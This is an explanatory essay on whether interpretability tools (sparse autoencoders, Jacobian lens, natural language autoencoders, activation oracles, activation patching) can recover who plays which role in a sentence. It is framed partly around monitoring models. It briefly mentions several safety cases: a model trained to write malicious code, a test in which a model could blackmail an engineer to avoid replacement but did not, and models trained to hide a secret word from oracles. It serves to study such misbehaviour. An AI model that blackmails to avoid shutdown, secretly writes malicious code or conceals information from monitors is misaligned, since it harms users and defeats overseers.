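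The results were weaker in the robustness stage. When Munigety changed the sentence to a cleft ("it was Tom who handed a…"), the features stayed nearly as active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42. With eight new names, the model still answered perfectly, but none of the ten most selective features was the strongest for any of them. One feature was the strongest for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. A reader who sees the first of these features in a list can't tell whether the recipient is Anna or Mark.

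When used as monitors, the features separated the two kinds of test prompt perfectly, even after the wording changes. But the negative prompts didn't contain the name, so a feature that detected the name in any role would also have separated them.

### Can a dictionary store every combination?

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, set out what SAEs would find if models combined concepts in various ways. To distinguish a duck perched on a capybara from a capybara perched on a duck, a model could multiply each animal's vector by a matrix for its role before adding:

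r = Ax + By

If x is the animal on top and y is the one underneath, swapping the animals changes r. For a fixed set of roles, this code is a linear transformation of a tensor product code.

An SAE trained on such vectors would probably learn two features for each animal, one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features because they represent the same concept in different places. The dictionary would then pass a role-swap test in principle, though anyone who labelled both features "duck" would miss the difference in role. Wattenberg and Viégas also note that echo features may differ in their effects, so the feature that best predicts what a model will do may not be the best one for changing it.

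SAEs may store combinations as single features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that training favours short lists, and one feature for "red triangle" makes a shorter list than separate features for "red" and "triangle". An SAE can do this for combinations that are common in the training text, but 10,000 nouns in 20 roles would already fill a Gemma Scope dictionary twelve times over. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for an SAE to learn while "inspiring architecture" is too rare.

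Bolik and colleagues found limited support for the idea that features for combinations replace simpler ones. A feature for yellow shovels could explain why some of the shovel's own features switch off. But features also switched off in much the same way in SAEs designed to prevent such replacement, so the researchers doubt that replacement is the main cause.

A model might also bind words without combination vectors, by giving them matching markers like the binding vectors for "Greg" and "nurse". Wattenberg and Viégas worry that if these markers were effectively random in each text, no direction would recur often enough for an SAE to learn it. However, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found that models keep numbered slots for entities and relations in a small linear subspace, so an SAE could learn a feature for "second entity". A reader would still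 need to know who the second entity is.

Keeping a separate feature list for each token would avoid much of the problem. If the features for Ben and threat are both active at the token "Ben", their shared position indicates that Ben is the threat, so the dictionary needs only one feature for each name and one for each role. But the list at a name can include its role only if the earlier words have established it. In "It is Ana that you must protect from Ben", the words before "Ana" don't establish her role.

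### Combinations missing from the training data

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that SAEs did badly at identifying concepts in new combinations. They tested this with artificial activations whose true concepts they knew. For example, an SAE might be trained on activations that combine concepts 1 and 2 and others that combine 2 and 3, then tested on activations that combine 1 and 3.

An SAE computes its list in a single step. To test whether this caused the gap, the researchers replaced that step with a slower search for the best short list for each activation. The search didn't close the gap with the SAE's own feature directions, but it was nearly perfect with the true ones, so the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

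Role binding could be harder still. The concepts in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' work merely occur together, so a complete dictionary needs one direction for each. If an SAE uses separate directions for Ana-as-protected and Ana-as-threat, but Ana is never a threat in its training data, it has no examples from which to learn the second direction, and searching its dictionary won't find that feature.

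The missing direction might be predictable from the others. Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many echo features. If one transformation turned the protected feature into the threat feature for enough other people, applying it to Ana-as-protected would estimate Ana-as-threat.

Zhang and McCoy have evidence that this kind of prediction can work. They refitted tensor product codes to the three embedding models without any sentence that had one of seven nouns as subject or one of seven others as object. On the 5,145 sentences with at least one of these missing combinations, the codes explained 95% of the variation on average, compared with 97% for familiar combinations. Their constructed SAEs get each feature from a word's vector and a role's vector, so these SAEs can include a feature for a combination absent from the fitting data. Zhang and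 McCoy did not report how well such features work. A good test would build them for the fourteen missing combinations and score each one only against sentences that have the same noun in the other role.

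## Testing readouts in words

A sparse autoencoder's features need labels before anyone can read them, but some newer tools turn an activation directly into words. The simplest return a short list of words, which may still name concepts without showing how they relate. Others write whole sentences, which can state who is to be protected from whom but can also get this wrong.

### The Jacobian lens

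The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, scores every word in a model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model to say that word, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build one for each layer. They calculate how a small change to the residual stream at one token would change the final layer's vectors at that token and all later ones. For a single text this gives a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average it over many tokens in a thousand texts to get one matrix J, which stands in for all the remaining layers:

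scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the activation, norm rescales a vector, W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final vector into word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The reader sees the few words with the highest scores.

Each word has a lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises its score. These vectors affect what a model says. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens readout just before the model named it. When they replaced soccer's lens vector with rugby's, the model said "Rugby". Across many such categories, the replacement put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

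Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model binds these concepts together. They point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and that the model may add structure that no such list can reveal. In one of their safety examples, a model trained to write malicious code, the lens returned "secretly" and "trick". In another, it showed Sonnet 4.5 recognising suspicious search results as a prompt injection, which is someone else's attempt to trick the model. The word "trick" would fit both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model is doing the tricking or is the target.

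The averaging may remove the roles. Suppose a model has read "Protect Ana from Ben". Knowing the roles makes "Ana" a more likely answer to "Who needs protection?" and a less likely answer to "Who is the threat?" If the texts used for averaging call for both kinds of answer about equally often, the two effects cancel, and the lens vector for "Ana" responds to her equally in either role. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why role is hard to find in the part of an activation that the lens reads.

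A variant called the R-lens gives cleaner word lists in early layers. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which treats some parts of the network as constants when calculating derivatives, so that errors build up less. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the notes to a published set of both lenses, the two share the same forward pass and differ only in their gradients. In one passage, Dawlah and colleagues mistakenly describe the R-lens as identifying relations where the J-lens identifies concepts. The R-lens also returns vocabulary words, so there is no particular reason to expect it to show roles. In their experiments they use it properly, to check that a result doesn't depend on one lens.

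### Decoding roles from the lens component

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the part of an activation that the lens reads contains information about roles. The 600 families in their main set cover three pairs of occupations in four constructions: active or passive sentences, clefts, relative clauses, and sentences about giving. They read each model at one layer, about three quarters of the way through.

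They isolated the lens component by finding the lens vector with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating this on what was left until they had 16 vectors. They then trained linear probes on the component, on the remainder and on the whole activation. As a matched control, they also trained probes on a random subspace with 16 dimensions. These are the accuracies at the end of the sentence, for occupations that were in the training data:

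| Read from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Lens component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The top row is good evidence that the residual stream encodes roles, because a linear probe that only added a signal for which noun came first to a signal for the passive could correctly classify at most three of the four sentences in an active and passive family.

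The lens component contains a little role information. Its score of 57% is above chance, since the 95% margin would be about ±4 percentage points even with whole families as the unit. But the random subspace did at least as well. On the two Gemma models the gap is only 1.6 points, so the safer conclusion is that the lens component is no better than a random one, rather than worse. The order stayed the same with more flexible probes, including one that could multiply activation numbers together, and with other settings for the penalty on large weights, although the best of those settings raised the lens component to 0.645.

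The comparison is slightly unfair to the lens. The random subspace has the same 16 directions for every sentence, whereas the lens component uses whichever 16 vectors fit each sentence best, so its probe is trained on a changing set. Shortening the list may also cause much of the loss. A model has more lens vectors than its activations have dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues note that these vectors may span the whole residual stream. If they do, the scores for the entire vocabulary contain nearly everything in the activation, including the roles, but that list is too long for a person to read.

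The task may also not have required the models to put roles into words at that point. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after different questions. When the question was which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model read the passage. When the model only had to predict the next word, those words did not appear, although it correctly produced an adjective. In the study by Dawlah and colleagues, the question about roles comes after the sentence, and the probes read activations from before the question. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the top lens words for these sentences include "sentence", "noun" and "Passive", which describe the grammar rather than who did what. Asking the question first might bring the roles into the lens component.

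### Transfer to new occupations

For occupations not in the training data, every probe at the end of the sentence scored below chance: 0.320 for the lens component, 0.283 for the whole residual stream and 0.281 for the remainder. A probe that learns a separate rule for each pair of people could produce such scores. Since the whole residual stream did no better than the lens component, these results are not evidence against the lens.

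The scores at the occupation's own token are more useful, because the same label works there for every occupation.

| Read from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 0.594 | 0.644 | 0.601 |
| Remainder | 0.626 | 0.603 | 0.605 |
| Random subspace | 0.713 | 0.613 | 0.575 |
| Lens component | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.510 |

The highest possible score at that token is probably about 75%, so these scores are less poor than they look. On Qwen, the random subspace did better than the whole stream it came from, presumably because a probe with only 16 inputs is less able to memorise particular occupations. The lens component stayed near chance on all three models. This is the study's strongest evidence that the component lacks a general signal for role, though the evidence comes from only three pairs of occupations.

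### What the binding score measures

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by steering, which means adding a vector to an activation while the model runs. For each occupation, they looked for a direction that would push the model towards treating the occupation as the agent or, with the sign reversed, as the patient. One method subtracted the average activation for patients from the average for agents. It gave unstable directions at the end of the sentence and had no visible effect on answers. The other method averaged the gradient of the model's answer to the role question. On Gemma-3-12B, its directions changed the log-odds of the occupation by +0.94 with a push towards agent and −0.99 with a push towards patient, compared with −0.01 for a random direction.

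A push like this might change the role, or it might just make the model more likely to say "doctor". The binding score is meant to separate the two by checking whether opposite pushes change the gap in log-odds between the two roles:

binding score = gap without a push − average gap under the two opposite pushes

A push that makes "doctor" equally more likely in both sentences leaves the gap unchanged and scores zero, as intended. But a push that really changes the role can score zero as well. In this invented example, the log-odds start at +4 and −4:

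| Edit | Doctor is agent | Doctor is patient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −4 | 8 |
| Shift towards agent | +5 | −3 | 8 |
| Shift towards patient | +3 | −5 | 8 |
| Overwrite with agent | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Overwrite with patient | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Overwriting the role gives a binding score of 8, and shifting it gives 0. Suppose the model stores the role as a number, +1 for agent and −1 for patient, and its answer is proportional to that number. Adding 0.25 to the number acts directly on the binding but moves both answers by the same amount. Shifting gets a positive score only if the answers level off near the extremes, so the score measures this levelling off as much as binding.

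These are the results on Gemma-3-27B-IT. The control uses the direction for an occupation that isn't in the sentence.

| Size of push | Average change in log-odds | Binding score | Control's binding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.328 | −0.013 | −0.016 |
| 128 | 0.645 | −0.057 | −0.056 |
| 256 | 1.255 | −0.181 | −0.216 |

The scores are slightly negative, so the gap grew a little, and they are about the same for the control. The other two models also showed no effect beyond the control's. These results rule out that the pushes overwrote the roles. The direction could still be related to binding, because the pushes were small. The gap in the doctor and lawyer example was 10.25, and even the largest change here, 1.255, is only about an eighth of that.

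Asking a second question would better distinguish the two effects. A push that only promotes the word "doctor" should make it a more likely answer to both "Who treated someone?" and "Who was treated?" A push that makes the doctor the agent should make "doctor" a more likely answer to the first question and a less likely answer to the second.

A failed check on the editing method also weakens the steering result. Dawlah and colleagues exchanged the lens components for two occupations, such as doctor and nurse, which should have made the model more likely to name the other occupation. They required a change in probability of at least 0.05, but the largest on any model was 0.0048. The effect may have been this small because they edited only one token, whereas Gurnee and colleagues, whose exchanges usually worked, edited every token. Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that the failure limits what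 the steering result can show.

The other weakness is that the steering test may not be testing the lens. It adds the steering direction to the whole residual stream, and neither method of finding that direction restricts it to lens vectors.

### Removing the lens directions

In a third test, Dawlah and colleagues removed the part of the activation that lay along the ten most active lens vectors, then asked about roles. Because any such edit might harm the model in general, they also asked a recall question about which person matched a professional cue. The binding deficit is the proportional loss in log-odds on the role question minus the proportional loss on the recall question. These are the results for edits at the occupation's token:

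| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Binding deficit | Deficit for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3% | 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0% | 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Gemma-3-27B-IT clearly lost some of its ability to assign roles, but its accuracy on the recall question was still 92.0%. The result held with two other lenses, including an R-lens. Qwen lost almost nothing, even though the lens edit changed its activations about five times as much as the random edit did. Edits at the end of the sentence had almost no effect on any model.

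The result for Gemma-3-12B seems unclear, which leaves one model with damage specific to binding, one without and one undecided. Dawlah and colleagues count Gemma-3-12B as showing no such damage, because recall accuracy fell too and the two tasks failed a requirement that they be equally difficult. But the deficit already subtracts the loss in recall. The difficulty requirement concerns accuracy before any edit, so it shouldn't depend on which token they edit, yet they mark it as failed at the occupation's token and met at the end of the sentence.

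The damage to Gemma-3-27B-IT doesn't contradict the poor decoding results. When "doctor" comes first in a sentence, the vector at that token can't contain the doctor's role, so an edit there can't remove the role. But the edit could remove something the model needs later to work out the role, such as a marker that links the doctor to the verb. A component can therefore be necessary for binding even if the binding can't be decoded from it. Gemma-3-27B-IT was also the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions, so it's unclear whether that training or its size explains the difference.

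### Natural language autoencoders

A sentence can specify who is manipulating whom, which a list of words can't do. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle was going to replace it and was having an affair. It didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention any suspicion of a test. A tool that describes activations in sentences produced "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The concepts model, scenario and manipulate would fit a plan to manipulate Kyle just as well. The sentence identifies the model as the target, but that still has to be tested.

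The tool is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to reproduce the activation. Both are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and then trained together. The verbaliser is rewarded more the closer the reconstruction is to the original, and penalised for drifting too far from its initial style of writing. After training, the reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

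This training only weakly rewards stating roles correctly. If the difference between "Protect Ana from Ben" and "Protect Ben from Ana" accounts for 1% of the variance, the verbaliser is penalised very little for getting it wrong. It may score better by using its limited words to describe the topic, the style and the last few tokens.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct roles either. Suppose the verbaliser always swapped the two names and the reconstructor always swapped them back. The reconstruction would be just as close, but every stated role would be wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that a consistent change in what words mean that the reconstructor undoes leaves every reconstruction score the same. Training on ordinary summaries makes such a swap unlikely, but the reconstruction score couldn't detect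 it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, similarly argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

### False details in the explanations

NLA explanations contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or other details. For example, an explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. This suggests that NLAs may do poorly on role-swap tests, where both sentences have the same theme and only the details differ.

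*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four published NLAs for open models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and checked them against the source text, leaving out predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

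The explanations are still informative. From them alone, a language model could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates more than 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, better reconstruction came with more false claims and worse writing. They also tried rewarding an explanation for how much it helps recover an activation from a noisy copy. This reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B, and by about 9 to 12 percentage points on two other models.

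Denamganaï tested whether such explanations help a monitor tell a true account from a false one. He had a language model write a true account of each of about 95 conversations, then change one or two details to make false versions. A second language model ranked the accounts using only the NLA's explanation. He scored this second model by how much of the gap it closed between a baseline, which used shuffled explanations, and a perfect score. If the baseline were 25%, for example, ranking the true account first 40% of the time would gain 15 of a possible 75 points, or 20%.

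| Evidence given to the monitor | Gain on true versus altered accounts |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92% to 100% |
| NLA explanation, Gemma-3-12B | about 25% |
| NLA explanation, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |

Monitors were much better at identifying which conversation an explanation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% on Qwen. The explanations therefore contain enough information to identify a conversation but not to determine its details. The altered accounts added details that were absent from the conversation, such as an object or event. Swapping roles adds nothing new, so it may be even harder to detect.

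Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in claims that recur in explanations at several tokens, since these are more often true. Recurrence is less helpful for checking claims about roles. In "Protect Ana from Ben", only the tokens from "Ben" onwards can contain the full binding of names to roles, and explanations biased towards one plausible arrangement could repeat the same error at each of those tokens.

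### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions such as "Who is to be protected?" about an activation. It is usually a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. In the version that Denamganaï used, the prompt contains a placeholder token. After the second layer, the oracle scales the activation to the length of the vector at that token, adds it to that vector, and then answers as usual. The oracle is trained on questions about hidden instructions, properties of a text and the words near the activation, all with known answers.

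An oracle can be asked about roles directly, whereas an NLA's explanation might not mention them. But the oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by around 10% in either direction. Their oracles also made things up confidently. One that was asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks invented an explanation about memorable brand names. A tester should therefore ask about both roles in several wordings, and ask the same questions about sentences in which neither person needs protection.

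An oracle can fail to report a concept that is present. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model recovered the secret word from one group of these copies 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on copies with a different secret word, and to 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. The word was still detectable inside the oracle, which had apparently learned to leave out something that was always present in its training. If the same happens with goals, an oracle trained on a model that always protects Ana could be worse at reporting that goal.

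An oracle can also answer correctly by inferring the roles itself. Bersia and Gaintseva give their oracle one activation for each token, from which it could recover the words "protect", "Ana", "from" and "Ben" in order and work out the roles, as any competent language model can. A right answer would then not show whether the model under study had bound the names to roles. Giving the oracle only the vector at the full stop makes it harder to recover the words in order. Another control is to give it activations from an early layer, where the words are present but the model is unlikely to have bound the names to roles. If the oracle does equally well there, it is probably inferring the roles itself.

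### Scoring explanations of role-swapped sentences

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct role-swap test of NLAs or activation oracles. Lek and colleagues come closest. They use "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" to explain one of their measures, but they tested 658 pairs of texts with similar wording, not role swaps.

Their measure is easy to adapt. A judge, which is another language model, sees an explanation but not the sentence, and answers a question such as "Who is to be protected?" The measure compares the probability it gives the right answer with the explanation of the correct sentence and with the explanation of the swapped one:

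separation = log(probability with the matching explanation / probability with the swapped sentence's explanation)

If both explanations say only that someone needs protection, the judge gives Ana 50% each time and the separation is log 1 = 0. If they state the roles clearly and correctly, the probabilities might be 95% and 5%, for a separation of log 19 = 2.9. Explanations that consistently reverse the roles would give −2.9.

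The separation can be positive even when the judge gives a wrong answer. Suppose the judge gives Ana 90% after reading the explanation of "Protect Ana from Ben" and 60% after reading the explanation of "Protect Ben from Ana". The separation is log(90/60) = 0.4 for the first sentence and log(40/10) = 1.4 for the second, but the judge names Ana both times, which is wrong for the second sentence. The tester should also report how many families the judge gets entirely right.

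It also helps to separate the ways in which an explanation can fail. Here are four possible explanations of "Protect Ana from Ben":

| Explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| An instruction to protect Ana from Ben | right |
| An instruction to protect Ben from Ana | reversed |
| An instruction about protection, mentioning Ana and Ben | roles missing |
| An instruction to protect Maria from a burglar | wrong participants |

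If right and reversed explanations are equally common, the tool identifies the roles no better than chance, even if its sentences are fluent. If most explanations omit the roles, the tool is reporting concepts but not how they relate. The judge needs a "not stated" option, because a forced choice would count about half of the omissions as right by chance. Verbalisers also produce a different text each time, so the tester should collect several explanations for each activation and score them all.

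An NLA's reconstructor allows another test. The tester takes an explanation that states the roles, swaps the two names, and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the version with the correct roles usually gives a vector closer to the real activation, the activation contains role information that the reconstructor can use, even if the verbaliser often states it wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already steered a model with edited explanations. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation, which changed the rhyme in a poem about half the time. Unlike that edit, swapping two names introduces no new words, so it would test the roles alone.

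Dawlah and colleagues suggest comparing their results with an NLA on Gemma-3-27B-IT. That model would be a good place to start, since it answered nearly all of their role questions correctly and an NLA for it is already public. The NLA reads layer 41 and their probes read layer 46, so they would need to refit the probes before comparing the two.

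## Testing activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information that Ana needs protection from Ben. An explanation in words may state this correctly even if the model never uses it. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, the source, and saves an activation. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, the base, and replaces the matching activation with the saved one before the later layers run. If the answer moves towards the source prompt's answer, the saved activation contained something that the model uses.

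### A worked example

Let the base prompt be "You must protect Ana from Ben. The person to protect is", and let the source prompt be the same with the names exchanged. The measure is the log-odds of "Ana" against "Ben" as the next word. With invented numbers, the experiment goes like this:

1. On the base prompt the log-odds are +3, so "Ana" is about 20 times as likely as "Ben".
2. On the source prompt they are −3. The researcher saves the residual stream vector at the first full stop, in a middle layer.
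3. The researcher reruns the base prompt with the saved vector in place of its own. The log-odds are now −1.5.

The normalised effect is the share of the distance from base to source that the patch covers:

normalised effect = (base − patched) / (base − source) = (3 − (−1.5)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it moved the model's log-odds to match the source's. In this example, the patched model's odds favor "Ben" by about 4.5 to 1.

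The same effect can leave the answer unchanged. If the base were +5 and the source −1, an effect of 0.75 would bring the log-odds to +0.5, and the model would still answer "Ana". The tester should therefore also count how often the answer changes. The ratio is also unreliable when the log-odds for the two prompts are close. With a base of +0.2 and a source of −0.1, a random shift of 0.3 toward the source would count as a complete success. Dividing the average shift across all families by the average gap avoids this problem.

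Repeating the patch at every token and layer produces a map of where the relevant information is. The tester knows some of the map's entries in advance and can use them to check the code. The two prompts are identical before the first name, so patches there must have an effect of 0. A patch at the last token of the last layer must have an effect of 1.

### Separating roles from names

Exchanging the names in a fixed sentence changes too much at once. In an early layer, patching the token after "protect" replaces "Ana" with "Ben", so the prompt effectively becomes "protect Ben from Ben". The model will probably answer "Ben", but the patch changed only the name, because the word in that slot had the protected role in both prompts.

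A patch at the full stop has a similar problem. In the source prompt, Ben is both the person to protect and the first person named. A vector that encoded only "Ben is named first" could have the same effect as one that encoded "Ben is the person to protect".

Clefts let the tester change one thing at a time. Suppose the base sentence is "It is Ana that you must protect from Ben", and the tester patches in the activation at the full stop from each of three source sentences. The last two columns give the answer the model should produce after each patch.

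| Source sentence | Differs from the base in | If the vector encodes roles | If it encodes only name order |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is Ben that you must protect from Ana. | order and roles | Ben | Ben |
| It is Ana that you must protect Ben from. | roles | Ben | Ana |
| It is Ben that you must protect Ana from. | order | Ana | Ben |

The usual exchange of names, shown in the first row, can't distinguish the two hypotheses. The second row keeps the names in place and swaps only their roles. This also allows a patch at the token "Ben", which has a different role in each sentence. A patch at "Ana" would do nothing, because the two sentences are identical up to that point.

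Even then, the vector at "Ben" might encode only that the name comes straight after "protect". A source sentence with different wording can test this. In "You must not let Ana hurt Ben", Ben is the one to protect, but the word "protect" is absent and the names are in the same order as in "You must protect Ana from Ben". If patching from the first sentence into the second still moves the answer towards Ben, the vector probably encodes something closer to his role.

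### The paraphrase patch

The third row of the table is a paraphrase control, so the patch should not change the answer. The formula for the normalised effect doesn't work here because it divides by the difference between the base and source log-odds, which is close to zero. The tester can divide by the gap from the role swap instead. If that gap is 6 and a paraphrase patch lowers the log-odds from +3 to +2.7, the effect is 0.3 / 6 = 0.05.

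A large effect may occur because the vector encodes where the answer is rather than who it is, so it does not mean that the model has misread the sentence. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example from GPT-2 small. One of their prompts is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and another has "John and Mary" instead. The correct answer to both is "Mary", and the model gets over 99% of such prompts right. But when they patched the whole residual stream at the last token after layer 8, the model preferred "John" 54.8% of the time.

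Earlier work on the same model explains this. At that point the vector in effect signals "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name", depending on where the giver's name is. That signal is correct only in the prompt it came from. A tester who only swapped names in a fixed sentence would have wrongly concluded that this vector encodes who gives and who receives.

### Why a late patch always works

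The model chooses the next word using only the last layer's vector at the last token. Replacing that vector gives an effect of exactly 1 for role swaps, but it would do the same for prompts about sums or capital cities. The vector already contains the answer, so the patch shows nothing about how the model represented the roles that led to that answer.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) show in *Mixing Mechanisms* that a vector can switch from holding a pointer to the answer to holding the answer itself in a single layer. They used lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question. In one experiment, the source prompt's answer was a word, such as "cod", that didn't appear in the base prompt. Patching the last token's vector in Gemma-2-2B at one layer didn't make the model say the new word, but patching it at the next layer did. At the earlier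 layer, the vector still held a pointer, which had no target in the base prompt.

Tests for roles can also use different names in the source and base prompts. For example, the source could be "You must protect Cleo from Dan" and the base "You must protect Ana from Ben". If the model answers "Cleo" after the patch, the patch has transferred a name. Layers where this happens are too late to test role encoding.

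### Three ways to look up a name

The main experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues asks what kind of pointer the vector holds. The base prompt is the list above with the question "What does Tim love?", so its answer is "tea". In the source prompt the pairs are Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea, and the question is "What does Ann love?" The researchers chose the pairs so that each kind of pointer leads to a different word in the base prompt:

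| Content of the patched vector | Name of the mechanism | Answer in the base prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "look in the second pair" | positional | jam |
| "look for what goes with Ann" | lexical | ale |
| "look for pie" | reflexive | pie |
| nothing relevant | none | tea |

They ran this on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others landed on a group close to the right position. There the models also used the other two mechanisms, relying mostly on the lexical one when the answer came last in its group and on the reflexive one when it came first. They used the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first because the vector at an early word can't contain a later word,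 so the model has no "Tim goes with tea" stored at "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula that combines the three mechanisms and fitted it to the results of patching Gemma-2-2B. On new combinations, its predicted distributions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with only an exact positional pointer scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from assigning every group the same probability. The full formula's close match is much stronger evidence than a changed answer, because the formula predicts which wrong answers the model will give and how often.

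A role-swap sentence has only two or three names, and short lists are where the positional mechanism does best. Position is therefore the main rival to role in these tests. Adapting the design by Gur-Arieh and colleagues would separate the two, but it takes four people and two different questions:

- Base: "From Ben you must protect Ana while Cleo and Dan wait. The person to protect is"
- Source: "While Ana and Dan wait, you must protect Ben from Cleo. The person to stop is"

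The source prompt's answer is Cleo, who is the threat and the fourth name. After a patch at the last token, an answer of "Ben" would mean that the vector points to the threat, and "Dan" would mean that it points to the fourth name. "Cleo" would mean that it points to Cleo herself or already contains the answer, and "Ana" would mean that the patch had no effect.

### Patching part of a vector

Patching a whole vector moves everything in it, including the topic, the wording and possibly the answer. A narrower test replaces only the part that lies in a chosen subspace. For a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, Makelov and colleagues write the patch as

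patched = base + (p_source − p_base) × v

where p_source and p_base are the dot products of v with the two activations. If the base is (2, 7), the source is (−2, 4) and v is (1, 0), the patched vector is (−2, 7). The first number comes from the source, and the second stays as it was.

Researchers often combine activation patching with an explicit hypothesis about the computation, written as a small program with variables such as "person to protect". The program predicts the answer after every patch. A patch used this way is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches for which the model gives the predicted answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that in practice researchers estimate this accuracy from a random sample of prompts.

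The subspace usually comes from distributed alignment search, a method that *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) develops further. The method uses gradient descent to rotate the activation space so that patching a few of the rotated dimensions gives the highest accuracy. Because the search is fitted to the model's answers, it needs the same precautions as a probe, including a test on new names and new sentence forms. If the search covers late layers, it can simply find the direction for the answer.

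*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that the accuracy measure assumes that different variables occupy separate parts of the activation. A tensor product code violates this assumption because it multiplies each role by a filler. A direction learned at the full stop from Ana and Ben could therefore reverse every answer about them but have no effect on answers about Cleo and Dan. A linear probe can fail on new participants for the same reason. A name's own token is a better place to look for a direction that works for every participant.

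### Binding vectors

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) introduced the idea that models bind by adding vectors to words. They gave LLaMA-30B short passages about two people, for example one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lives in. They hypothesized that the model attaches one tag to both "Alice" and "France" and another to both "Bob" and "Thailand", then answers by finding the country whose tag matches the person's.

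They first patched whole tokens. Replacing the activation at "France" with one for a country from another passage made the model associate Alice with the new country and did not change Bob's answer. This fits the hypothesis, since the new activation would also have carried the tag for "first pair".

To isolate the tags, they took the average activation at the second person's token over 500 samples and subtracted the average at the first person's. The names average out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first person's activation and subtracting it from the second's should exchange their tags. They did the same for the countries. These are the shares of answers that were right according to the original passage:

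| Edit | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

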